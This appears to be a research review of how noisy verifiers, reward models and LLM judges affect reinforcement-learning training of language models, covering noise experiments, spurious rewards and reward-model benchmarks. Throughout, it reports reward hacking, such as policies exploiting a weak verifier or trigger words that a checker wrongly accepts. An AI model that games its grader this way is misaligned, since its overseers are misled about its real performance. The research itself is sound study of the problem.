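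After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because the comparison included a reward model built to be accurate but uninformative. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on the choice of reward models.

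A second experiment used four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. Variance therefore helps only when it reflects real differences in quality. The team also ran comparisons with GRPO and thinks its conclusions apply to that method too.

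### Why the winner's score is too high

Random errors add variance of the unhelpful kind, and this has a predictable effect on whichever answer scores highest. The top answer is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky in its grading. If true rewards and errors both follow a normal distribution and are independent of each other, then:

expected true lead = observed lead × (variance of true rewards) ÷ (variance of true rewards + variance of errors)

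For the rubric with 12 criteria and 20% errors, the backward correction makes each answer's expected score equal to its true reward, but raises the standard deviation of the errors from 0.12 to 0.19. If the true rewards of a policy's answers have a standard deviation of 0.20, true differences then account for about 52% of the variance in the scores. On average, the highest-scoring of eight answers will have an apparent lead of 0.40 over the group's mean, but a true lead of only 0.21. Choosing the answer with the highest true reward would give an average lead of 0.28.

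Each corrected score is right on average, but the winning answer's score is nearly twice as high as it should be, because selection favours answers whose errors happened to be positive. This is regressional Goodhart, a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people select on it. It can happen without the policy exploiting anything. On a pass/fail prompt that the policy gets right 5% of the time, the same verifier passes 23% of answers, and only 17% of those are right.

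The effect matters whenever the same scores are used both to choose something and to report how good it is. Examples include picking the best of several answers, choosing winners and losers for DPO, and keeping the checkpoint with the highest score. Grading the chosen items again removes the inflation if the new errors are independent of those in the first grading.

During GRPO training, the verifier makes new errors on new answers, so chance errors don't accumulate in the average reward. If the errors are random and their rates stay fixed, the proxy reward rises by J times the rise in the policy's true reward, so the apparent gain is smaller than the real one. Fixed random errors therefore can't make the proxy reward rise faster than the true reward. When it does, either the verifier's error rates have changed or the policy has found a feature that the verifier overrates.

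## Training on deliberately wrong rewards in code, maths and science

A program can check answers in coding, mathematics and multiple-choice science, so researchers can measure directly how much grading errors harm a policy. They corrupt a known share of the rewards during training, then score the finished policy with the uncorrupted check. Apart from chance differences between runs, any drop in score compared with clean training comes from the corruption. Rad and colleagues used this design to test their equation. The design is rarely possible with rubrics, because nobody has the true verdicts.

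### Flipping unit-test results

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset and tested it on 90 others. Each problem has three unit tests, and a program's reward is the share it passes. An answer without a properly marked block of code gets −0.25. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, the team either flipped every test result for all 16 answers in the group, with a set probability, or left them all unchanged.

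The table gives the average score at two fixed points late in training.

| Groups flipped | Runs | Score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
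| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The starting model scored 0.487, and clean training raised this by about 40 points. Flipping 20% of groups reduced the gain by 0.6 points, which is less than one of the 90 problems contributes to the score. But the interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points, so the result doesn't establish that 20% noise is harmless. At 30%, the loss was about 2 points. Comparing each run's best checkpoint gives almost the same loss, with an interval that excludes zero. These intervals cover differences between training runs but not the choice of test problems, which would add more uncertainty.

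Repetition may explain why the loss grows so sharply at 40% noise. With 48 problems per step, the policy trains on each of the 374 problems about 33 times in 260 steps. At 30% noise, fewer than one problem in a hundred has flipped results in most of those repetitions, compared with about one in eight at 40%.

Training with 40% reward noise mostly made the policy less consistent. At the best checkpoints, the policy trained with clean rewards solved 81.4% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 75.6% for the policy trained with noise. With 16 attempts per problem, both solved 89.4%.

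At 50% noise the test results carry no information on average, yet the runs' best checkpoints averaged 0.599, 11 points above the starting model. Plesner and colleagues did not corrupt the penalty for missing code, and early answers often ran out of space before finishing. Part of the 40-point gain therefore probably came from learning to finish answers and mark the code, which flipped test results do little to prevent. The researchers say they can't fully separate this effect from better programming.

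In a small science check, they also trained Qwen3 8B on 250 GPQA questions and tested it on the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. Its best score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5% noise and 0.603 with 30%. They ran each setting once, using a variant of GRPO. The gain is about 12 questions, so even if noise had removed a third of it, the difference would have been only about four questions.

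### Errors that strike together

The main experiment flips the rewards for whole groups, but the same number of errors can follow other patterns. Plesner and colleagues compared four patterns at a noise rate of 10%, using Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, a model from another developer. The table shows each pattern's final scores and its nearest equivalent in rubric grading.

| What flips together | Nearest equivalent with a rubric | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
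|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | A perfect verifier | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all answers | No realistic equivalent | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all answers | The verifier reads a criterion backwards | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one answer | The verifier misreads an answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| A single test result | A slip on one criterion | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Both models did worse when errors affected each answer separately, because such errors can give equally good answers different rewards. By contrast, when all 16 programs for a problem pass all three tests, flipping every result, or flipping one test's result for every program, keeps the rewards equal, so the policy doesn't change.

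If all 16 programs in a group are correct and each has its own 10% chance of a flipped reward, there is an 81% chance that at least one gets the wrong reward. When exactly one does, it scores 0 while the others score 1, and its advantage is −3.75, so GRPO pushes the policy hard away from a correct program. The advantage is the same if the error marks only one of that program's three tests as failed. If each test result instead has its own 10% chance of a flip, the chance of at least one error among the group's 48 results is over 99%. Groups in which every program is correct become more common as the policy improves.

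When the answers to a problem differ in quality, flipping the whole group's rewards 10% of the time still leaves, on average, nine correct updates for every reversed one. Flipping the result of one test for every program does even less harm when the programs differ greatly in quality, because with three tests, a program that passes them all still beats one that fails them all by 2/3 to 1/3. Flipping one test does more harm when the programs are similar in quality, because a program that fails only that test now gets the top score.

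The evidence for this ranking is thin. Apart from the clean and whole-group runs, each score in the table comes from one or two runs. The results also differ between models on whether it is worse to misgrade a whole answer or a single test.

### False positives and false negatives

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, training Qwen3 8B with one seed for each combination. The table shows the best score in each run.

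| False-negative rate | 5% false positives | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

Comparing runs with swapped error rates, such as 40% false negatives with 5% false positives and the reverse, cannot show which error does more harm, because of how the team injected the errors. For each group of 16 answers, one random draw decided whether every pass became a fail, and another decided whether every fail became a pass. If only one of these happens, all 16 answers get the same reward and the policy learns nothing about which program is better. If both happen, the advantages reverse.

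With 40% false negatives and 5% false positives, a group keeps its correct advantages 57% of the time, loses them 41% of the time and has them reversed 2% of the time. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages. Two runs with swapped rates therefore differ almost entirely by chance, so the gap between them is a useful estimate of how much single runs vary. The largest such gap is 2.6 points (0.886 and 0.860), more than the loss from 30% noise in the main experiment.

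*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites this work for the advice to put precision first. The latest revision of the cited work doesn't give that advice and explains why the grid can't support it. The runs by Rad and colleagues, in which false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, are better evidence on whether to put precision first.

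The bottom right cell adds to the doubts about formatting. Both rates there are 50%, so the test results again carry no information on average, yet the policy reached 0.781. In half the groups all the test results are identical, and only the penalty for missing code separates the answers. A policy may therefore make much of its gain on MBPP without learning from the tests, which would make any verifier look better than it is.

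### A model in place of the tests

Two further runs used a grader closer to a learned verifier. A language model read each program and test and predicted, without running the program, whether it would pass.

| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3 30B verifier | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3 4B verifier | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The policy trained with the 4B verifier peaked at step 39 and then declined, while the verifier's rewards kept rising. Both verifiers had recall above 90% on their own policies' answers, but the 4B verifier had lower precision.

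The 4B verifier did more harm than cruder noise with a similar or worse F1. Its F1 was between about 0.72 and 0.85. If 80% of programs truly pass a test, randomly flipping 40% of the results would give an F1 of about 0.71. Yet policies trained on 40% whole-group flips finished at 0.812, 16 points above the one trained with the 4B verifier. The likely reason is that the verifier repeatedly misjudged the same kinds of code, which the policy could learn to write.

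Plesner and colleagues say the 4B run is consistent with reward hacking but do not claim to have found what the policy exploited. Each verifier supplied the rewards for only one run. The rewards rose on the training problems while the scores fell on the test problems, so the two curves don't measure the same answers. The verifier runs may also have treated missing code differently from the other runs. Even so, a 16-point gap is large compared with the chance differences in the grid.

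### Gains from random rewards

In mathematics, one result seemed to show that the accuracy of the reward hardly matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
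| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin-toss reward has a J of zero, so the policy shouldn't learn anything from it. On models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, coin-toss rewards and rewards for wrong answers mostly had no effect or made the model worse.

A habit of this model explains part of the result. Before training, 65% of its answers worked through the problem in Python code, although it could not run the code. The answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28%. Training on coin-toss rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 95%. Without any training, making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from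 36.8% to 15.2%.

A random reward can strengthen a habit because of GRPO's clipping rule. Suppose the rule limits a token's change in probability to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12. One with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping can limit how far its probability falls but not how far it rises. Over many random updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady gain disappeared, though performance in single runs still rose or fell by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper. In the revised abstract from February 2026, they attribute the gains to clipping and say that such gains don't reflect a real improvement in ability.

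Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. From this partial text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. They then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly destroyed the model's ability.

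The clipping and memorisation explanations are compatible, since clipping can amplify a model's habits and memorised solutions may be among them. Neither explanation is settled. According to Gupta and Joshi, the later study *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping bias is too small to matter and finds gains outside the Qwen family. It holds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's answers are.

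### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a more basic problem with the "wrong answer" reward, which is that some of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. They read 20 of these answers in the dataset from Shao and colleagues and judged 8 of them correct. Some problems have several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. The researchers then checked the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge, and removed 16.4% of it. Finally, they checked 100 examples by hand and found no judging errors.

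They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong answer keys. Compared with a policy trained on correct keys, this one scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on the AIME competition problems and 8.5 lower on the AMC ones. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

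The word "destructive" fits some of these results better than others. After the cleaning, the gap between correct and wrong keys on MATH-500 was 9 points, up from the 5 that Shao and colleagues had reported. The policy trained entirely on wrong keys still beat the starting model on the first attempt, but did up to 6.1 points worse when both had several attempts at each problem. So it had become more consistent but could solve fewer problems. The cleaning also provides no evidence about the coin-toss result, which used no answer keys.

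Zhu and Kang's evidence from real annotation errors is stronger. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected examples. Models trained on the originals scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a corrected test set. The models came from several developers, so a peculiarity of Qwen can't explain the lower scores.

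When half the mathematics answer keys were wrong, five modified versions of GRPO performed about the same as the ordinary version, finishing 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. One of the five was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which was given the true error rate. The correction assumes that errors are unrelated to the question, but a wrong key affects the same question every time.

### Why the results differ

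Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in the kind of noise they use. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and of the 16 rollouts, ten give 12, four give 15 and two give something else. If the noise flips every grade in the group, all six wrong answers are rewarded, but the grading will probably be correct the next time the question comes up. If the answer key wrongly lists 15, that answer is rewarded every time. When no rollout gives 15, they all get zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

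A "50% noise rate" therefore means different things in different studies. The loss was more than 50 points in code, where half the groups had reversed rewards, and 3 to 7 points in mathematics, where half the questions had a wrong key. At a 10% rate, wrong keys did more harm, with a loss of 1.5 points compared with 0.6 for reversed rewards. Reversed rewards are resampled, so the errors largely cancel out while they are a minority, but wrong keys do some damage at any noise rate.

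Wrong keys also do more harm when they are easy for the policy to match. In Zhu and Kang's main experiment, the keys were the starting model's own mistakes, and the policy earned 149% more reward on them than on correct keys as it learned to repeat errors it already tended to make. When they used random numbers as keys, the policy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model. One possible reason is that a rollout that matches a random number is usually the only one in its group to do so, which gives it an advantage of nearly 4.

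The choice of model explains other differences. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were flipped on 30% of questions. Memorisation could also affect work on newer Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, the policy in the main MBPP experiment, though its tests involved mathematics. MBPP has been public since 2021, and Plesner and colleagues report no check for memorised problems.

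The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower on MATH-500 with its official chat format than without it, so much of an apparent gain from training can come from overcoming the effect of the prompt format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outperform the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Comparing against clean training avoids most of this problem. Training with Zhu and Kang's format-only reward is a useful second baseline because it shows how much a policy can gain without any information about correctness.

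### From unit tests to rubrics

The result at 20% noise is encouraging for one kind of rubric error, occasional mistakes unrelated to the answer. Even for these, the experiment's conditions were favourable, because the errors affected whole groups and changed each time a problem was repeated, and each problem came up about 33 times. When errors affected single verdicts, a rate of only 10% lowered Qwen3 8B's score by about 3 points. Errors also have less chance to cancel out in a rubric run that uses each prompt only a few times.

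A rubric verifier probably repeats most of its errors. A verifier that scores a negative criterion backwards will do so whenever that prompt returns, which works like a wrong answer key for part of the rubric. One that counts confident wording as evidence will do so in every answer that uses such wording. This second error can be worse, because the policy can produce more of that wording.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues trained a policy on simple arithmetic tasks. With clean rewards, the policy reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any wrong answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. When it instead accepted any wrong answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing a trigger only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit the error.

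Persistent errors do much less harm if the policy can't find a way to produce them. The same survey describes a study of MBPP's original tests, some of which let wrong programs through. These errors raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2.

Real errors also fall between the shared and separate patterns in the MBPP experiment. One study in the survey found a correlation of 0.53 between a mathematics checker's errors on eight answers to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of that. A developer can measure the pattern for a rubric verifier by labelling several answers to each prompt and grading each answer more than once. Errors that disappear on regrading are mostly random. Errors are more worrying when they recur on some answers to a prompt but not others, especially if the misgraded answers share a feature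 that the policy could easily copy.

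## Judges of overall quality: do accuracy scores predict the trained model?

Rubric verifiers are recent, and researchers have studied graders that judge an answer as a whole for longer. Most of these graders are reward models, which are trained on people's or models' preferences to score answers. Some newer ones are language models that generate a grade as text. In studies of both kinds, very inaccurate graders produced bad policies, but among reasonably accurate graders, accuracy was a poor predictor of which grader would produce the best policy.

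### How a reward model learns and how it is scored

A reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

probability that A is better than B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

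If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that A is chosen over B is 73%. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable.

The usual test of a reward model is how accurately it ranks new pairs of answers, where random guessing scores 50%. RewardBench, published in 2024, became the most widely used set of these pairs. This accuracy is more relevant to training than agreement on single criteria because it measures whether the reward model correctly orders answers to the same prompt. But it ignores the size of the differences between scores, which affects how fast some algorithms learn, and the test answers usually come from models other than the one being trained.

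### Proxy scores and reference scores

To see how a reward model's errors affect a policy, researchers need correct scores for the policy's answers at many points in training. People are too slow and expensive to provide them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) instead treated one model's scores as correct. That model labelled the data for training other reward models, called proxies, and scored the policies trained with those proxies.

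As training went on, the proxy's score kept rising while the stand-in's score began to fall. This is reward hacking, which the literature on reward models usually calls overoptimisation. A KL penalty brought no measurable improvement in the stand-in's score. Most later studies use the same design, which makes exact comparisons possible. However, the stand-in is itself a model, and its mistakes are treated as the truth.

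Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, trained ten reward models and ten policies of varying quality from LLaMa2-7B, using different amounts of data from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They ran PPO, the predecessor of GRPO, on every combination, and GPT-4 graded the trained policies' answers from 1 to 10. Better reward models and better starting policies generally led to better trained policies, but past a certain quality, improving either one added nothing.

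To find out why, the team took pairs of answers from two of the policies and asked human annotators which answer they preferred. The best reward model disagreed with the annotators on about 40% of the pairs (the paper's abstract gives 35%). A larger base model didn't raise agreement, which was 60.5% with a 7B model and 60.4% with a 70B one.

The reward model was already weak on the StackExchange test pairs, where its accuracy was apparently 66.1% (the column headings in the paper's table look swapped). Its 40% error rate on the policies' own answers means that its accuracy fell by only about six points. Some of that drop may come from the annotators, who would also find it hard to choose between two similar answers.

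Lu and colleagues then looked for the prompts on which the reward model's errors could do the most harm. For each prompt they collected bad answers and calculated, in outline:

risk = sum over bad answers of (probability that the policy writes the answer × how far the reward model overrates it)

Removing the riskiest 20% of prompts produced better policies and reduced the levelling-off, while removing a random 20% had no significant effect. The method worked best with bad answers GPT-4 had written and worst with answers built by automated attacks on the reward model. The reward model reliably misjudged the attack answers, but the policy would almost never write them. An audit that uses artificial answers can therefore find many errors that don't matter in training.

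The formula makes sense, but the implementation uses the logarithm of the probability, which seems to give unlikely answers more weight instead of less. The experiment is better evidence for removing prompts where the reward model makes mistakes than for the particular weighting.

### How well accuracy predicts the policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the relationship itself. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and randomly reversed a different share of the preference labels for each. Every reward model then took a turn as the stand-in for the truth, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 comparisons. For each one they calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

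share of gain = (gain from optimising for the proxy) ÷ (gain from optimising for the stand-in)

The stand-in measures both gains. If optimising for the stand-in raises its score by 2 points, and optimising for the proxy raises the same score by 1.5 points, the share is 0.75.

The team optimised the policy with PPO, without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n. In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one to use, without any training of the policy. The table shows how well a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench predicted its share of the gain.

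| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between accuracy and share of gain (Pearson) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| The same, using ranks only (Spearman) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Average of 1 ÷ rank for the policy of the most accurate proxy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Wen and colleagues call this correlation of 0.64 weakly positive. It isn't weak by most standards, but accuracy explains only about 41% of the variation between policies, and proxies with similar accuracy produced quite different results.

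The last row is the most useful to someone choosing a reward model. Its value would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always produced the best policy, and 0.5 if it always produced the second best. Choosing one of the nine proxies at random would give 0.31 on average. So choosing by accuracy is clearly better than chance, but often misses the best proxy.

Choosing a grader in practice is probably harder than this. Some of the proxies were deliberately corrupted, and it is easier to predict that a badly corrupted grader will do worse than to choose between two good ones. All ten models also came from the same base model and the same preference data. A bias common to all of them would not count as an error, because the stand-in would have it too.

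### Which accuracy to measure

How well accuracy predicted the outcome depended on the test pairs, but taking the answers from the policy itself made little consistent difference. With answers from Llama-3-8B, the model being optimised, the rank correlation was 0.65 for PPO and 0.64 for best-of-n, compared with 0.61 and 0.75 for RewardBench's original answers.

The quality of the answers mattered more. The most informative pairs for PPO set a very good answer against a middling one, while those for best-of-n set a middling answer against a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model more often scores very good answers. A developer planning a long training run should therefore test the verifier on answers better than those the policy currently produces.

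The prompts used to measure accuracy should also resemble those the policy will face. Under best-of-n, accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the gain on maths prompts, compared with only 0.24 for accuracy on code pairs. Under PPO this pattern disappeared, and accuracy on maths pairs barely predicted the gain on maths prompts (0.15). The team thinks this may be because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's answers to others.

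Another option is to compare more answers to each prompt. With five answers instead of two, the rank correlation for PPO rose from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the measure. For the same total number of labelled answers, using more answers per prompt generally worked better than using more prompts. But ranking five answers takes more comparisons than choosing between two, and when the number of comparisons was held fixed, the extra answers gave no significant advantage under PPO.

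Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, barely predicted the policy's quality, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

In theory, accuracy is enough in one special case, regressional Goodhart with normally distributed scores and errors. It then determines how much of a high-scoring answer's apparent lead is real. Wen and colleagues computed this relationship numerically, but their equations also simplify to:

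real share of the lead = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

The real share is 21% at 65% accuracy, 50% at 75%, and 90% at 90%. If errors worked like this, two reward models with the same accuracy would be equally good.

In the best-of-n experiments with one stand-in for the truth, the true score hardly fell however strongly the team selected for the proxy's score. With another stand-in, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. The errors must therefore have had some pattern that selection could exploit, and accuracy doesn't measure that pattern.

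### RewardBench 2

By 2025 the best reward models scored so well on RewardBench that the Allen Institute for AI, which had led its development, built a harder successor. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Five parts of the benchmark cover factual accuracy, following exact instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. A sixth, called Ties, uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It penalises a reward model whose scores differ more among right answers than between right and wrong ones.

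The team again used best-of-n and PPO to test whether the benchmark predicts how well a reward model works in practice. For best-of-n, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had not yet had preference training, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and their average best-of-n results on seven other tests was 0.87.

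PPO takes much more compute, so the team ran it with only 17 reward models. Each run trained the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. The table groups the reward models by how closely they matched the policy. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
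|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, strong | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu, weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, but trained only on another preference dataset | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine strong reward models, benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but PPO results span only 1.2. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score, 55.5. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Ivison and colleagues had reported in 2024 that reward models of different accuracy performed about equally well in PPO.

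The three weak models show that accuracy still matters at the low end. The worst of them scored far below chance on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it lost 16 points. So a developer can use the benchmark to rule out bad reward models, but scores above about 50 did not help in choosing between reward models built from Tulu.

Part of the flatness may come from how the team reported its PPO results. It tried several settings and kept the best checkpoint for each reward model. If a weaker reward model led to a good policy at first and a bad one later, this method would hide the decline. A developer without a trusted test for picking the checkpoint could see larger differences between reward models.

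### Why best-of-n is easier to predict

Best-of-n is nearly the same task as the benchmark. The reward model scores a few answers from a fixed model to pick a good one. An error can lead to a bad choice, but it doesn't affect the next set of answers. In PPO or GRPO, each error changes the policy slightly, and the changed policy generates the next answers to be scored.

Best-of-n also limits how far the answers can move from what the policy normally writes. The standard measure of this distance, the KL divergence, follows a simple formula:

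KL divergence of best-of-n = ln(n) − (n − 1) ÷ n

Choosing from 16 answers gives a KL divergence of 1.8 nats from the original policy, and choosing from 1,000 gives only 5.9. The chosen answer is always one the original policy could have written, so an error that affects only very unusual answers will rarely matter. Training has no such limit and can make a rare kind of answer common over hundreds of steps.

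Finally, best-of-n uses only the top answer, so the reward model doesn't need to rank the other 15 correctly or get the gaps between their scores right. But in training, the score of every answer affects the update.

The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the best scores of the 17 on the benchmark and in best-of-16. But in PPO they raised the policy's average by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, while the nine strong Tulu-based models raised it by 5.4 to 6.6. A second set of runs with a weaker KL penalty showed the same pattern. Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

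The paper describes this as a matter of lineage, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B come from the same base model and differ only in their later training. The team didn't run PPO with reward models from other developers, because a reward model with a different tokenizer is complicated to use. The result might be worse across unrelated families, but the team didn't test that. The cause is also unclear. In a separate check, reward models slightly preferred answers from their own base model, but it's hard to see how that could remove most of the benefit of training.

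Graders that read and write text seem to have this problem less. For example, GPT-4o-mini was a useful verifier for Qwen2.5-7B in the rubric experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. A developer who uses a rubric verifier from another family has less reason to worry than one who uses a reward model, but could still run a short trial with the actual policy.

### Judges that reason before they score

The most direct evidence on language-model judges comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team at Meta and Yale. The team compared judges that reason before scoring an answer with judges that score it immediately. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning is visible. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the team used these scores both to train the smaller judges and to test the final policies.

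The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 scored answers. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its score, and then trained with GRPO on this reward:

reward = 1 − (error in the score ÷ 9)²

A judge that is three points off still gets 0.89. This second stage mainly improved the format of the output, reducing how often the judges produced unusable text from 5–10% of the time to less than 1%.

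The team measured each judge's accuracy by its agreement with the reference judge's scores on 738 answers, using Krippendorff's alpha. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also treats a score of 8 as closer to 9 than to 2. The paper multiplies alpha by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Training on the reference scores greatly increased alpha, from 41.7 to 87.8 for the 14B judge without reasoning, and removed most of the gap between judges with and without reasoning.

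The team then used the judges to train three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Runs lasted up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which ran only the reasoning judge. By the end, nearly all the policies received close to the maximum score from their own training judge, but the reference judge gave them very different scores on 1,000 new prompts.

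| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | 89.7 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the reference judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Failed to reach a high level; reward hacking |
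| 8B, reasoning, never shown the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Failed to reach a high level; reward hacking |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse on average than with long |

Agreement does not separate the judges that produced good policies from those that produced bad ones. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge less often than the 14B judge without reasoning did, yet the policies trained with the 4B judge got far higher reference scores. Three of the judges had an alpha of about 86, but their policies had three different outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement in the table was one of those that led to reward hacking.

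A larger non-reasoning judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tried with the 14B judge and the Llama policy. Reasoning alone was not enough. The smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7B, also led to a decline, though a milder one than its non-reasoning counterpart, and an untrained Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring brought only limited improvement.

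### Distillation, rubrics and longer reasoning

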